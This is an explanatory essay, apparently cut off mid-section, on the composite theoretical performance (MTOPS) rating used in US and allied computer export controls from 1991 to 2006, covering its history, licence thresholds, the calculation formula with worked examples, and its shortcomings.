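# Composite theoretical performance: the MTOPS rating in computer export controls and its lessons for measuring AI by compute

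## Why export controls needed one number for a computer's speed

Composite theoretical performance (CTP) was a rating that the United States and its allies used from 1991 to 2006 to decide which computers companies could export freely and which needed a government's permission. It expressed each computer's speed as a single figure, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated this figure from the machine's specifications with a formula printed in the export regulations, without running any program on the machine.

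An export licence is a government's consent to send a particular item to a particular buyer in another country. Most goods don't need one. Governments require licences mainly for "dual-use" goods, which have both a military use and a civilian market. Fast computers are dual-use because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the Commerce Department issues the licences, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy help it review applications, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

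One country's refusal to sell a computer achieves little if an ally sells the same machine. In 1949 the Western allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), a White House announcement, listed its members as the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members kept a common list of controlled goods, and each could block another's sale. CoCom ended in 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is looser. Its members agree on a list and report their sales to one another, but each decides its own licences and none can veto another's sale. Under a separate agreement,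 the United States and Japan, which made nearly all supercomputers, had coordinated their sales of them to other countries since 1984. To interpret an export threshold, a reader therefore needs to know whether it was set by CoCom, Wassenaar, the agreement with Japan or the United States alone.

### A line the exporter can check

Under the American rules of the early 1990s, a "general licence" was a standing permission that any exporter could use without applying, while a "validated licence" required an application and a review. The exporter had to work out which licence its product needed before shipping it.

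A rule that covered "powerful" computers would be useless, because two companies with the same machine could interpret it differently, and neither could be sure that an official would agree with it a year later. A numerical threshold avoids this argument, provided that everyone gets the same number for the same machine. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that ran the controls, gives the example of a company that wants to send a workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in India. The workstation also contains a fast graphics accelerator, capable of 10 million three-dimensional vectors a second. The company can still ship it under a general licence, because exporters were to look at the CTP and, with two exceptions, ignore every other technical parameter.

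One rating could also be checked against several limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), an earlier rule, set separate limits at 260, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 MTOPS, and which of them applied depended on the destination and the type of licence. A manufacturer that had calculated a rating of 800 MTOPS for its machine could use that figure to look up the rules for every country.

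### What there is to count

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out a program's instructions. It works in time with an electronic clock, and each tick is called a clock cycle. A 500-megahertz processor goes through 500 million cycles per second. The amount of work it does in each cycle depends on its design.

Computer arithmetic comes in two kinds. Fixed-point arithmetic keeps the decimal point in one place, which suits whole numbers, such as those used in counting, addressing and most business data. Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so the same storage can hold the mass of an electron or a star. Scientific and engineering programs rely heavily on it. For either kind, the word length is the number of bits in the numbers an operation works on, such as 8, 16, 32 or 64. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes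 more circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit ones, so anyone counting operations has to decide how much more weight to give the longer one.

A speed rating can also measure either the most a machine could do, its peak performance, or what it does on a real program, its sustained performance. Suppose a 500-megahertz processor can finish two floating-point operations in every cycle. Its peak performance is 1,000 million operations a second. On a real program, though, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. If they are busy a quarter of the time, the sustained performance is 250 million operations a second, and on another program it might be 50 million or 700 million. Peak performance can be calculated from a specification sheet, while measuring sustained performance requires running a chosen program on a working machine. CTP, as the word "theoretical" suggests, was calculated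 from specifications.

### From processing data rate to CTP

The export rules had already used a single number, the processing data rate (PDR), which measured a computer in bits per second. It was a weighted sum of the bits in an instruction and the bits in the numbers it worked on, divided by the time the instruction took. A computer's PDR was the higher of its results for fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. Officials had built up the definitions over 15 or 20 years, and by the late 1980s people were getting different values for the same machine.

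Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, described ambiguities in how the regulation measured speed. She worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Bureau of Export Administration sponsored her report. The regulation timed each instruction from the computer's "most immediate storage" but left unclear whether this included the registers, the small stores inside the processor. A draft Defense Department handbook seemed to include them in its technical discussion but left them out of one worked example. In another example, the machine overlapped successive operations. Lawrence's interpretation of how much they could overlap gave an execution time 25 per cent shorter than the handbook's, and therefore a rate a third higher for that operation on the same hardware.

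The rule could also rank two computers in the wrong order. Lawrence used the limits then recently in use for exports to China, under which a computer could get a licence only if it met one of two conditions: a total PDR of at most 100 million bits per second with at most 134.5 million bits of memory, or a PDR of at most 155 million with at most 72 million bits of memory. A computer with sixteen processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and with 8 million bits of its own memory, met the first condition. Because the processors did not share memory, the rule treated them separately, giving the computer a PDR of 88 million and 128 million bits of memory. If a computer had just two of the same processors sharing 80 million bits of memory, the rule counted one in full and the other at three quarters, for a PDR of 88 + 66 = 154 million. This smaller computer could not go to China, because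 its PDR was too high for the first condition and its memory too large for the second.

In November 1990 President Bush asked the Bureau of Export Administration to open negotiations on new supercomputer controls, and the bureau proposed a new measure, CTP, along with them. Gordon Bell, a computer designer who was then chief scientist at Stardent Computer, thought this was a waste of time. In *If You Like Pointless Exercises*, he argued that PDR was tolerable because it was close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised and could be confirmed with a test program. No machine could deliver its CTP, he wrote, because the formula combined logical, whole-number and floating-point operations, word lengths and assorted constants into a kind of operation that no computer performs. He preferred to base the limits on the results of standard test programs.

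Bell's defence of PDR is hard to reconcile with what Lawrence had found two years earlier. A rating that competent readers calculate differently is of little use to an exporter, even if an experiment could settle a given case. Bell's complaint about CTP is harder to dismiss, because no test could show whether a rating under the adopted formula was right or wrong.

The allies were already using the new unit when CoCom met in May 1991 to overhaul its list. CoCom judged that computers available outside its member countries had a CTP of at most 26 MTOPS, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998). The members planned to have the new list fully in force by 1 September, and the White House said that it lifted controls on most of the computers the United States exported. According to GAO, the Commerce Department began using MTOPS the same year.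 The disputes over PDR are the most likely reason for the switch, but that is an inference from the timing, and Bell attributed the switch to bureaucratic appetite.

Chip makers had to calculate a rating for each processor they made, and computer makers had to do the same for each system they built. In outline, the formula took the speed of every arithmetic unit, adjusted it for word length, and combined the results into a total for the machine.

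### The thresholds and their dates

Earlier legal definitions of a supercomputer used millions of floating-point operations per second. Johnston reports a threshold of 160 in a 1988 statute, then 100, 150 or 300 from 1990, depending on the country. These figures do not convert directly into MTOPS, so the MTOPS series begins with the threshold of 195 that the United States and Japan agreed on, which McLoughlin and Fergusson date to 1992.

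From 1996 the speed above which the United States required an export licence for a computer depended on the buyer's country. Exports to Tier 1, chiefly Western Europe, Canada and Japan, needed no licence at any speed. Tier 2 included South Korea and much of Latin America and Central Europe. Tier 3 included China, India, Russia and Pakistan, and its threshold was higher for civilian buyers than for military ones. The United States allowed almost no computer exports to Tier 4, which consisted of countries such as Iran and North Korea.

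| MTOPS | What the level marked | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | US supercomputer definition | | 1992 |
| 1,500 | US supercomputer definition | September 1993 (as 2,000) | 24 February 1994 |
| 2,000 | US line, tier 3, military buyers | 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 |
| 7,000 | US line, tier 3, civilian buyers | 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 |
| 10,000 | US line, tier 2 | 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 |
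| 28,000 | US line, tier 3, all buyers | 30 August 2000 | Immediately |
| 190,000 | US line, tier 3, all buyers | January 2002 | 2002 |
| 190,000 | Wassenaar list level (28,000 before) | December 2002 | 10 December 2003, in US rules |

The threshold a government announced sometimes differed from the one that took effect. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that the United States would raise its supercomputer threshold to 2,000 MTOPS and ask CoCom to raise its own level to 500. Japan would go no higher than 1,500 for supercomputers, so the American rule that followed in February 1994 set the threshold at 1,500. It gave CoCom's new level as 260.

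In 2002 the United States raised its tier 3 threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without consensus in Wassenaar, whose members agreed to the figure that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), from the renamed export bureau, records that American rules adopted the Wassenaar change a year after that. Until then, a computer rated at 100,000 MTOPS, for example, was still on the control list, but a company could send it to a tier 3 country under a "licence exception", a standing permission with conditions attached.

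### Choosing a number: August 2000

The administration gave two reasons for the thresholds in its 1996 rule. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be sold openly around the world within two years, and it had found a significant number of strategic uses for computers rated at 10,000 MTOPS and above.

By August 2000 the market had become the main consideration in setting the control threshold. The fastest mass-market microprocessor that summer rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip in the autumn, along with a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000. They expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001. Commerce officials believed that nobody could control products made in such volumes, so the administration set the tier 3 threshold at 28,000, just above that rating. The separate threshold for notifying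 the Commerce Department before shipping stayed at 12,500 until February 2001.

GAO does not mention that the figures it reports are inconsistent. Four chips at 6,100 would total 24,400, which is close enough, but eight would total 48,800, almost twice the 26,000 in the forecast. Perhaps the larger machine was to use a slower chip (26,000 divided by eight is 3,250, within the range already on sale), but that is a guess.

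The military value of a 28,000-MTOPS computer had little to do with the choice of threshold. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 fell between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released to civilian buyers in tier 3. The choice is defensible because an American licence requirement will not keep a computer from anyone if several countries mass-produce it, whatever its military uses. But a threshold set this way depends on a sales forecast, which can be wrong.

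In January 2002, the administration raised the control threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It justified the increase by predicting that servers containing 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten companies the administration had named as producers. As of May, one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Others had no plans to, because they lacked software and customers for it.

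### An outdated line and an unsound measure

People who complained about MTOPS in these years often had one of two quite different faults in mind, and they call for different remedies.

Export thresholds would have gone out of date even if CTP had ranked every computer in its true order. Johnston notes that by 1993 the 195 MTOPS threshold was holding up sales of workstations. By McLoughlin and Fergusson's account, new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the rating that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier. Governments can update thresholds by hand, as the United States did seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising them nearly a thousandfold in total, or they can tie them to something that changes on its own. A subpanel in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had already recommended in 1991 that supercomputer thresholds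 track advances in computing. Thresholds can also be moved too early, as the Itanium forecast showed.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix a measure that ranks computers in the wrong order. Suppose two machines do the same work in the same time, but one is rated at 20,000 MTOPS and the other at 30,000. With a threshold of 28,000, only the second needs a licence. Raising the threshold to 40,000 frees both, but another equally capable pair will then fall on either side of it. The Commerce Department's technical advisers warned that systems with the same capability would be treated differently. Government, industry and academic specialists who met in December 1997 concluded that the real performance of delivered systems could differ from the calculated figure by up to a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen. Yet less than three years later the administration set its threshold 2,000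 MTOPS above the rating of the machine it meant to release, a margin of under 8 per cent.

The two faults can occur together. By 2002 GAO was objecting both to the forecast behind the 190,000 MTOPS threshold and to MTOPS itself as a flawed measure. The Commerce Department replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance in 2006. Its Federal Register notice, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), cited two defects in CTP that a higher threshold would not have fixed: it was difficult to calculate and had "significant shortcomings in the ranking of computers".

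## How the formula rated a single processor

The CTP formula was in a technical note at the end of *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the American export regulations. In the 2001 version, an engineer rated a machine in three steps. The first two produced a rating for each computing element (CE), and the third combined those ratings into a total.

A computing element was usually smaller than a processor. The export regulations defined it as the smallest unit that produces an arithmetic or logical result (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001). This usually meant one arithmetic logic unit, the block of circuitry that adds, multiplies or compares numbers. One chip could contain several, and the engineer had to evaluate each one separately. Circuits that only ran a disk drive, a communication link or a screen did not count.

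### Step 1: the calculating rate

The first step is to find the element's effective calculating rate, R, in millions of operations a second. R is one divided by the execution time, t, which is how many microseconds (millionths of a second) one operation takes. If an addition takes 0.01 microseconds, R is 1/0.01 = 100, or 100 million additions a second.

For floating-point arithmetic, the engineer works out this rate for addition and for multiplication and keeps the faster one:

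R = the larger of 1/t(add) and 1/t(multiply)

If the element can do neither, the formula uses its division time instead. An element with no floating-point arithmetic has a floating-point rate of zero.

Fixed-point arithmetic, which covers whole numbers, earns less:

R = 1/(3 × t(add))

An integer addition therefore counts a third as much as a floating-point addition of the same duration. If an element can multiply integers but not add them, its rate is 1/t(multiply), with no division by three. The rate for simple logic circuits, which compare or flip bits without doing arithmetic, is divided by three. The regulation doesn't explain these differences. The drafters may have weighted each operation by how much circuitry it needs, since multiplying two integers takes far more than adding them, but that is a guess from the pattern.

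Most fast processors start one operation before finishing the last, and the formula rates them at the full speed this overlap allows. For example, a floating-point adder may need four clock cycles to add two numbers. If it is built as a pipeline of four stages, each stage can take the next pair of numbers as soon as it has passed on the last. At 200 MHz, a clock cycle lasts 0.005 microseconds and a four-cycle addition takes 0.02, so an adder that finished each sum before starting the next would complete 50 million a second. With the pipeline full, one sum comes out every cycle, or 200 million a second. The engineer uses the faster figure, so R is 200. This assumes that another pair of numbers is always ready and that no addition depends on the result of the one just before it, but in many programs neither condition holds for long.

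When an element completes several identical operations in one cycle, its execution time is the cycle time divided by the number of operations. Two additions per cycle at 200 MHz give an execution time of 0.0025 microseconds and an R of 400.

If an element completes operations of different kinds in the same cycle, such as an addition and a multiplication, the engineer treats it as two computing elements, one that adds and one that multiplies. The engineer rates each one separately and combines them only when adding up the total.

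### Step 2: the word-length adjustment

So far an 8-bit addition and a 64-bit addition count the same. In the second step the engineer multiplies R by a word-length adjustment, L, to get the element's theoretical performance (TP):

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

WL is the word length in bits. At 64 bits, L is 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, so a 64-bit operation counts in full and shorter ones count for less.

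| Word length (bits) | L | TP if R is 200 | Length as a share of 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 32 | 2/3 | 133 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1/2 | 100 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 5/12 | 83 | 1/8 |

The credit falls more slowly than the word length because one third of the full 64-bit credit is fixed. An 8-bit operation handles an eighth as many bits as a 64-bit operation but gets five twelfths of the credit. L has no upper limit, and at 128 bits it would be 5/3.

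The engineer calculates TP at every word length that the element supports and keeps the highest result. Suppose an element can add either 100 million pairs of 64-bit numbers a second or 200 million pairs of 32-bit numbers. Its TP is 100 at 64 bits and 133 at 32 bits, so its rating is 133. The formula thus favours hardware that can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, which became a serious problem once manufacturers added multimedia instructions that handle many short numbers at once.

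Two further rules stop people from choosing a convenient word length. When an operation mixes numbers of different lengths, WL is the longest of them. A floating-point unit has separate circuits for a number's digits and its exponent, but the engineer must count them as one element with the full word length, typically 32 or 64 bits.

### A worked example

Take a processor that runs at 200 MHz and completes one 64-bit floating-point addition and one 64-bit floating-point multiplication in every cycle.

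1. A clock cycle lasts 1/200 = 0.005 microseconds.
2. Addition and multiplication are different operations, so the processor has two computing elements.
3. Each element has a rate R of 1/0.005 = 200.
4. At 64 bits L is 1, so each element has a TP of 200.
5. The first element counts in full. The second counts at 0.75, the aggregation coefficient for elements that share memory. The processor's CTP is 200 + 0.75 × 200 = 350 MTOPS.

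The same processor completes two operations in each of its 200 million cycles a second, so its peak performance is 400 million FLOP/s. The rating is an eighth lower than the peak, entirely because of the 0.75.

The example leaves out integer units for simplicity, though nearly every real processor has them. A 32-bit integer unit that completed one addition per cycle would have a rate of 200/3, or about 67, and a TP of about 44. If it could run alongside the two floating-point elements, it would add 0.75 × 44 = 33 MTOPS and bring the total to 383.

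American export rules set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS until February 1994, when the Bureau of Export Administration raised it. A computer built around one such processor, at 350 MTOPS, would have counted as a supercomputer before that change. By 2001, *Category 4* allowed exporters to send any computer of up to 6,500 MTOPS without a licence to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

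### What the engineer had to know

An engineer can calculate the rating from documents alone, without running a program and even before the machine exists. The calculation requires the clock speed, the word lengths, the execution times and a list of the units that can work simultaneously.

Lawrence had found that the processing data rate left it unclear whether to time an instruction from the processor's registers or from somewhere slower. Under the CTP note, the engineer uses the times for operations between registers if the processor has them. If it doesn't, the engineer uses operations between a register and memory, or, if there are none of those either, operations that start and end in memory. The engineer takes the shortest time that the manufacturer certifies, but ignores unusually short times that occur because some hardware multiplies by 0 or 1 much faster than by other numbers.

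Manufacturers certify their own execution times, and a company that wants its product to be exempt from licensing has a motive to overstate them so that the product seems slower. But the company also advertises the product's speed to customers, and an official can compare the two sets of figures.

Lawrence's other example depended on how far a machine overlapped its operations. Here too the CTP rules rely on what the company tells its customers. If a manual or brochure for the computer claims that operations run in parallel, the engineer has to assume that they do, so a manufacturer could not easily advertise parallel operation and then deny it on a licence application.

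To find which elements can operate at the same time, the engineer writes out a sequence of instructions, from the slowest element to the fastest. Suppose a processor has separate units for division, multiplication and addition, which take 20, 4 and 3 cycles, and that it can start one instruction per cycle. The division begins in cycle 1, the multiplication in cycle 2 and the addition in cycle 3. All three units are busy in cycle 3, so all three count towards the total. If the divider used the multiplier's circuits, the two could not overlap. The engineer would then compare the possible combinations and use the one with the highest CTP.

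This exercise takes more knowledge of the hardware than the rest of the method, because public documents might not mention details such as a shared circuit inside a divider. The clock speed, by comparison, is on the first page of a data sheet.

### Why officials wanted a rating on paper

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), officials required a rating to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and to produce a single number for each computer. The guide accompanied the formula that replaced CTP, but it attributes the same requirements to a November 1991 guide to CTP.

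Independence from software matters because software changes faster than hardware. According to the guide, tuning a program, or improving the compiler that translates it into the processor's instructions, can in some cases double its speed on the same computer. If officials had based thresholds on measured speed, a new compiler could have pushed a computer over the threshold after its sale. A company could also have lowered its computer's score by submitting a badly tuned program. A rating calculated from specifications stays the same unless the hardware changes.

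A designer could also calculate the rating before the processor was built. Raising the example processor's clock speed from 200 to 300 MHz, for instance, would raise its rating from 350 to 525 MTOPS. An official with the same manuals could repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

A program can run faster than a processor's CTP rating, although the Bureau of Industry and Security also describes CTP as a "not to exceed" value that holds whatever the computer's memory is like. The example processor rates 350 MTOPS, but a well-tuned program that kept both of its units busy 90 per cent of the time would run at 360 million FLOP/s. The ceiling on its floating-point speed is the peak of 400 million FLOP/s. CTP starts from peak rates and discounts them, so its relation to the peak varies from one design to another.

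### Checking the method against published ratings

Intel still publishes CTP ratings for customers in countries that require them, although the United States no longer does. Readers can use these ratings to test the claim that two people applying the formula to the same processor would get the same answer.

Intel lists the 4.00 GHz Pentium Gold G5620 at 218,000 MTOPS and the 2.40 GHz 6405U at 130,800. Both ratings are 54.5 times the clock speed in megahertz, as are those of the G5600T, the G5500 and others in the Pentium Gold family. The G5620 has twice as much cache as the 6405U. Cache is fast memory on the chip that can make a large difference to real programs, but the formula has no term for it.

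Dividing the rating of the 200 MHz processor in the example by its clock speed gives 350/200 = 1.75 theoretical operations per cycle. The figure for the Pentium Gold chips is about 31 times as high because they contain more computing elements and those elements can work on several numbers at once. The G5620 is a cheap desktop processor, yet its rating is above 190,000 MTOPS, the last threshold the United States set in that unit.

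The Pentium list gives totals without the working. For a chip with a more regular design, an outsider can reconstruct the working. The Xeon Phi 7290F, which Intel rates at 3,464,000 MTOPS, is a processor for scientific computing with 72 cores, each of them a complete processor in its own right. Every core has two vector units. In one cycle, each vector unit can carry out a multiplication and an addition on each of 16 sets of 32-bit numbers, which makes 32 operations. The clock runs at 1,500 MHz, so for one vector unit:

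R = 32 × 1,500 = 48,000

TP = 48,000 × 2/3 = 32,000

At 64 bits the unit handles half as many numbers, which gives a TP of 24,000, so the higher 32-bit figure applies. The chip has 144 of these units. The first counts in full and the other 143 count at 0.75 each, so the total is 32,000 × (1 + 0.75 × 143) = 3,464,000 MTOPS, which matches the figure Intel publishes.

Someone who has never used the chip can calculate the manufacturer's own figure from a few facts about its design, which is good evidence for the method.

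This sum treats each vector unit as one computing element that completes 32 operations. Under the American rule of 2001, however, a multiplication and an addition in the same cycle belong to two separate elements. The chip then has 288 elements with a TP of 16,000 each, for a total of 16,000 × (1 + 0.75 × 287) = 3,460,000 MTOPS. Intel's figure matches only the first count. Intel may regard a combined multiply-and-add instruction as a single kind of operation, or the countries that still use CTP may word their rules differently.

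On a chip with so many elements, the choice changes the total by only about 0.1 per cent, because nearly every element counts at 0.75 either way. It matters much more on a small machine. If the engineer treated the adder and multiplier of the 200 MHz processor as one element that completes two operations per cycle, its rating would be 400 MTOPS instead of 350. That 14 per cent difference exceeds the margin of under 8 per cent that the administration left between its threshold and the machine it meant to release in August 2000.

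Questions like this became harder to settle as chips grew more complicated. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that while CTP was in use, clock speeds rose almost a hundredfold and the number of logic gates (basic switching circuits) in a design rose at least a thousandfold. Processors that had once filled several chips came to fit on one, and then several processors shared a chip. Working out which elements could run together sometimes required proprietary details of the design, and even with these, experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value. An official with only the manual and the brochure could therefore no longer be sure of checking a company's figure.

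## How the ratings of many processors were combined

By the end of the second step the engineer has a rating for every computing element in the machine. In the third step the engineer adds these ratings together, but only the fastest element counts in full:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + C3 × TP3 + ... + Cn × TPn

TP1 is the rating of the fastest element, TP2 that of the next fastest, and so on down to the slowest. Each C is an aggregation coefficient, the fraction of an element's rating that is added to the total. Under *Category 4*, its size depends on how the elements are connected. The order matters because the first element's rating is counted in full. With a coefficient of 0.75, two elements rated at 200 and 44 MTOPS come to 200 + 0.75 × 44 = 233. Reversing the order would wrongly give 44 + 0.75 × 200 = 194.

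The discount accounts for the time processors lose when they work together. They wait for one another's results and for access to shared memory, so two processors rarely finish a job in half the time one would take.

### Processors that share memory

If the elements share memory, every coefficient after the first is 0.75. The 200 MHz processor from the earlier example has two elements of 200 each and rates 350 MTOPS. A server in which eight of these processors share memory has 16 elements:

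200 × (1 + 0.75 × 15) = 2,450 MTOPS

A much larger machine, with 256 of the processors sharing memory, has 512 elements:

200 × (1 + 0.75 × 511) = 76,850 MTOPS

The peak performance of 256 processors is 102,400 million FLOP/s, so the rating is almost exactly three quarters of the peak. Doubling the number of processors again would hardly change that proportion, because the 512th processor has the same weight, 0.75, as the second.

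Elements count as sharing memory if they can all use a common section of solid-state memory, whether main memory or cache. Sharing a disk does not count. Lawrence had found the processing data rate unclear about machines in which each processor has its own memory but can also reach every other processor's memory directly, with a somewhat longer delay. This definition seems to settle that case, since the processors have memory in common and so get 0.75 throughout.

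The rules allowed a concession for small machines. If the ordinary calculation gave no more than 194 MTOPS, the exporter could divide the coefficient of 0.75 by the number of elements sharing the memory. To qualify, no element or group of elements could rate above 30 MTOPS, and they had to share a single channel to main memory that only one of them could use at a time. Four elements of 30 MTOPS each would normally rate 30 × (1 + 0.75 × 3) = 97.5. With the concession, each coefficient falls to 0.75/4 = 0.1875, and the total is about 47.

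The people who wrote the formula knew that processors have to wait for memory, and that the wait grows as processors are added. They allowed for this only in machines too small to matter much. The limit of 194 MTOPS is one below the 195 that defined a supercomputer in American rules until 1994, presumably so that nobody could use the allowance to remove a machine from that class.

### Processors with separate memories

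In many large computers, each processor has its own memory and exchanges data with the others over channels. For these machines, the coefficient starts at the same 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, then falls to 0.60 for elements 33 to 64, 0.45 for elements 65 to 256, and 0.30 for every element after that.

The engineer then multiplies each coefficient by a factor k for the speed of the channels:

k = min(S/20, 1)

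S is the sum of the maximum data rates of all the channels connected to the element, in megabytes per second (MB/s). If the channels total 10 MB/s, k is 0.5 and the element loses half its remaining credit. At 20 MB/s or more, k is 1.

Most real machines have both shared and separate memory. Even in the example, each processor's adder and multiplier share a memory that the other processors can't use. The engineer therefore first combines the elements that share memory into a group with one rating, then combines the groups by the rule for separate memories. A group's coefficient depends on the number of its first element. The 17th processor, for example, contains elements 33 and 34, so it gets the coefficient for element 33, which is 0.60.

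For 256 processors with separate memories and 20 MB/s of channels each, the sum looks like this:

| Processors | First element of each | Coefficient | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 16 | 3 to 31 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| 17 to 32 | 33 to 63 | 0.60 | 9.6 |
| 33 to 128 | 65 to 255 | 0.45 | 43.2 |
| 129 to 256 | 257 to 511 | 0.30 | 38.4 |
| All 256 | | | 103.45 |

Each processor rates 350 MTOPS, so the machine rates 350 × 103.45 = 36,208 MTOPS, less than half what the same processors would rate if they shared memory.

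Now suppose that the channels total 5 MB/s per processor, which makes k 0.25. One more rule applies. The engineer leaves k out for elements 2 to 12 if the element or its group rates more than 50 MTOPS. Processors 2 to 6 begin with elements 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and at 350 MTOPS they are far above the limit, so all five keep their 0.75. From the seventh processor on, k applies:

1 + 5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × (10 × 0.75 + 16 × 0.60 + 96 × 0.45 + 128 × 0.30) = 29.425

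350 × 29.425 = 10,299 MTOPS

Because of this exemption, the first six processors contribute 1,663 MTOPS however slow their channels are. The exemption may have been meant to stop manufacturers from getting a small, powerful machine under a threshold by fitting it with slow channels, but *Category 4* gives no reason for it.

Because the coefficients fall, a machine's rating is less than the sum of its two halves' ratings. This mattered for upgrades, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* required exporters to state the CTP of the whole system after the upgrade. The bureau gave the example of a customer adding 140,000 MTOPS to a 69,000 MTOPS system, for a total of 209,000, but warned that the total was not always a simple sum. The difference is large in the 20 MB/s machine, where the first 128 processors rate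 22,768 MTOPS and a second, identical set adds only 13,440. If all the processors share memory, each half rates 38,450 MTOPS and the whole rates 76,850, only 50 less than the sum.

The falling coefficients also make it matter more whether hardware that multiplies and adds counts as one element or two, a question raised by Intel's rating for the Xeon Phi. If an engineer counted the example processor as one element of 400 MTOPS, a machine of 256 separate processors would have 256 elements instead of 512, and no coefficient would drop to 0.30. The coefficients would add up to 129.85 and the rating would be 51,940 MTOPS, 43 per cent above the figure for two elements per processor.

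The two-stage method can lower a rating when processors share memory, although one would expect sharing to raise it. Suppose special hardware joins 32 of the eight-processor servers, 256 processors in all, and gives each server 160 MB/s of channels. That is the same total as 20 MB/s for every processor, and the processors within each server now share memory too. The servers rate 2,450 each and their coefficients add up to 13.15, so the combined rating is 32,218 MTOPS, 11 per cent lower than the 36,208 without shared memory. The rating falls because the first stage counts only one element of each group in full, and there are now 32 large groups instead of 256 small ones.

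### A ceiling of 20 megabytes a second

Raising the channel speed from 5 to 20 MB/s multiplies the rating by three and a half. If the engineer then replaces the 20 MB/s channels with 2,000 MB/s ones, k is still 1 and the rating is still 36,208 MTOPS. CTP therefore contained a term for the connections between processors, contrary to what some of its critics implied, but the term stopped rising at 20 MB/s.

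A 64-bit number takes up 8 bytes, so a 20 MB/s channel carries 2.5 million of them a second. The processor can do 400 million operations a second, or 160 for every number that arrives. With a 2,000 MB/s channel, it can do 1.6 operations per number. A program whose processors rarely exchange data would run equally well with either channel, but one whose processors exchange data constantly would spend most of its time waiting for data with the slower channel.

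The ceiling also didn't depend on the processor's speed. A processor a hundred times slower, with a 20 MB/s channel, would carry out only 1.6 operations for every number that arrived, but its k would also be 1. Reaching the limit may have indicated a well-connected machine in 1991, but as clock speeds rose, badly connected machines could reach it too.

By 2001 *Category 4*, the same chapter of the regulations, separately controlled equipment for connecting computers if it carried more than 1,250 MB/s, over 60 times the speed at which k stopped rising. An exporter might need a licence for such a link, but its speed did not affect the rating of the computers it connected.

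### Machines on a network

Under the formula, the engineer had to add together the ratings of processors joined by hardware designed to make them work as one. An exporter could not avoid this by shipping a large computer as loose circuit boards, because boards designed to be combined were also controlled if the assembled machine could exceed the limit.

The engineer was not, however, to add together the ratings of machines connected by a local area network (such as the one in an office), a wide area network, a shared input/output device or any link that depended on software. If the 256 processors were in 256 separate computers on a local area network, each computer would be rated separately at 350 MTOPS.

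| Arrangement of the 256 processors | CTP (MTOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| All sharing memory | 76,850 | 75% |
| Separate memories, 2,000 MB/s each | 36,208 | 35% |
| Separate memories, 20 MB/s each | 36,208 | 35% |
| Separate memories, 5 MB/s each | 10,299 | 10% |
| Separate computers on a local area network | 350 for each computer | 0.3% |

Under the tier 3 threshold of 28,000 MTOPS that the United States set in August 2000, the first three machines would have needed a licence and the last two would not have.

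Without the exclusion, desktop computers exported to a large office could together have been rated as a supercomputer, and the rating would have changed whenever the customer connected another machine. But the exclusion makes the rating jump with the type of connection, regardless of its speed. Special hardware with only 5 MB/s per processor gives a combined rating of 10,299 MTOPS, 29 times that of a single computer on the network, even though the network could be faster.

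Whether exporters had to add connected machines together depended on the type of network. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the rule in its guide to the formula that replaced CTP, and described it as consistent with past practice under CTP. Exporters treated machines as separate if they were joined by an industry-standard network, including Ethernet, InfiniBand and Myrinet, but had to add them together if they were joined by a manufacturer's own high-performance network, such as SGI's NUMAlink. Two of the guide's worked examples use the same 2.6 GHz AMD processor. In a cluster of servers on Ethernet, only the four processors in a single server count, however many servers there are, while all 4,096 processors count in a Cray XT3, which has a proprietary network.

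The Commerce Department's technical advisers said that by 1999 people had built clusters from readily available components with a combined performance of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. GAO pointed out that the components were lower-performance computers that the United States did not control, yet their combined performance was far above the licence threshold for a single machine.

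### Where the coefficients came from

*Category 4* gives the coefficients without explaining them, and no source found so far explains how the drafters chose them. Bell, who saw the proposal in 1991, thought the coefficients were random. There is no evidence against his view for most of them, but the history of one can be traced.

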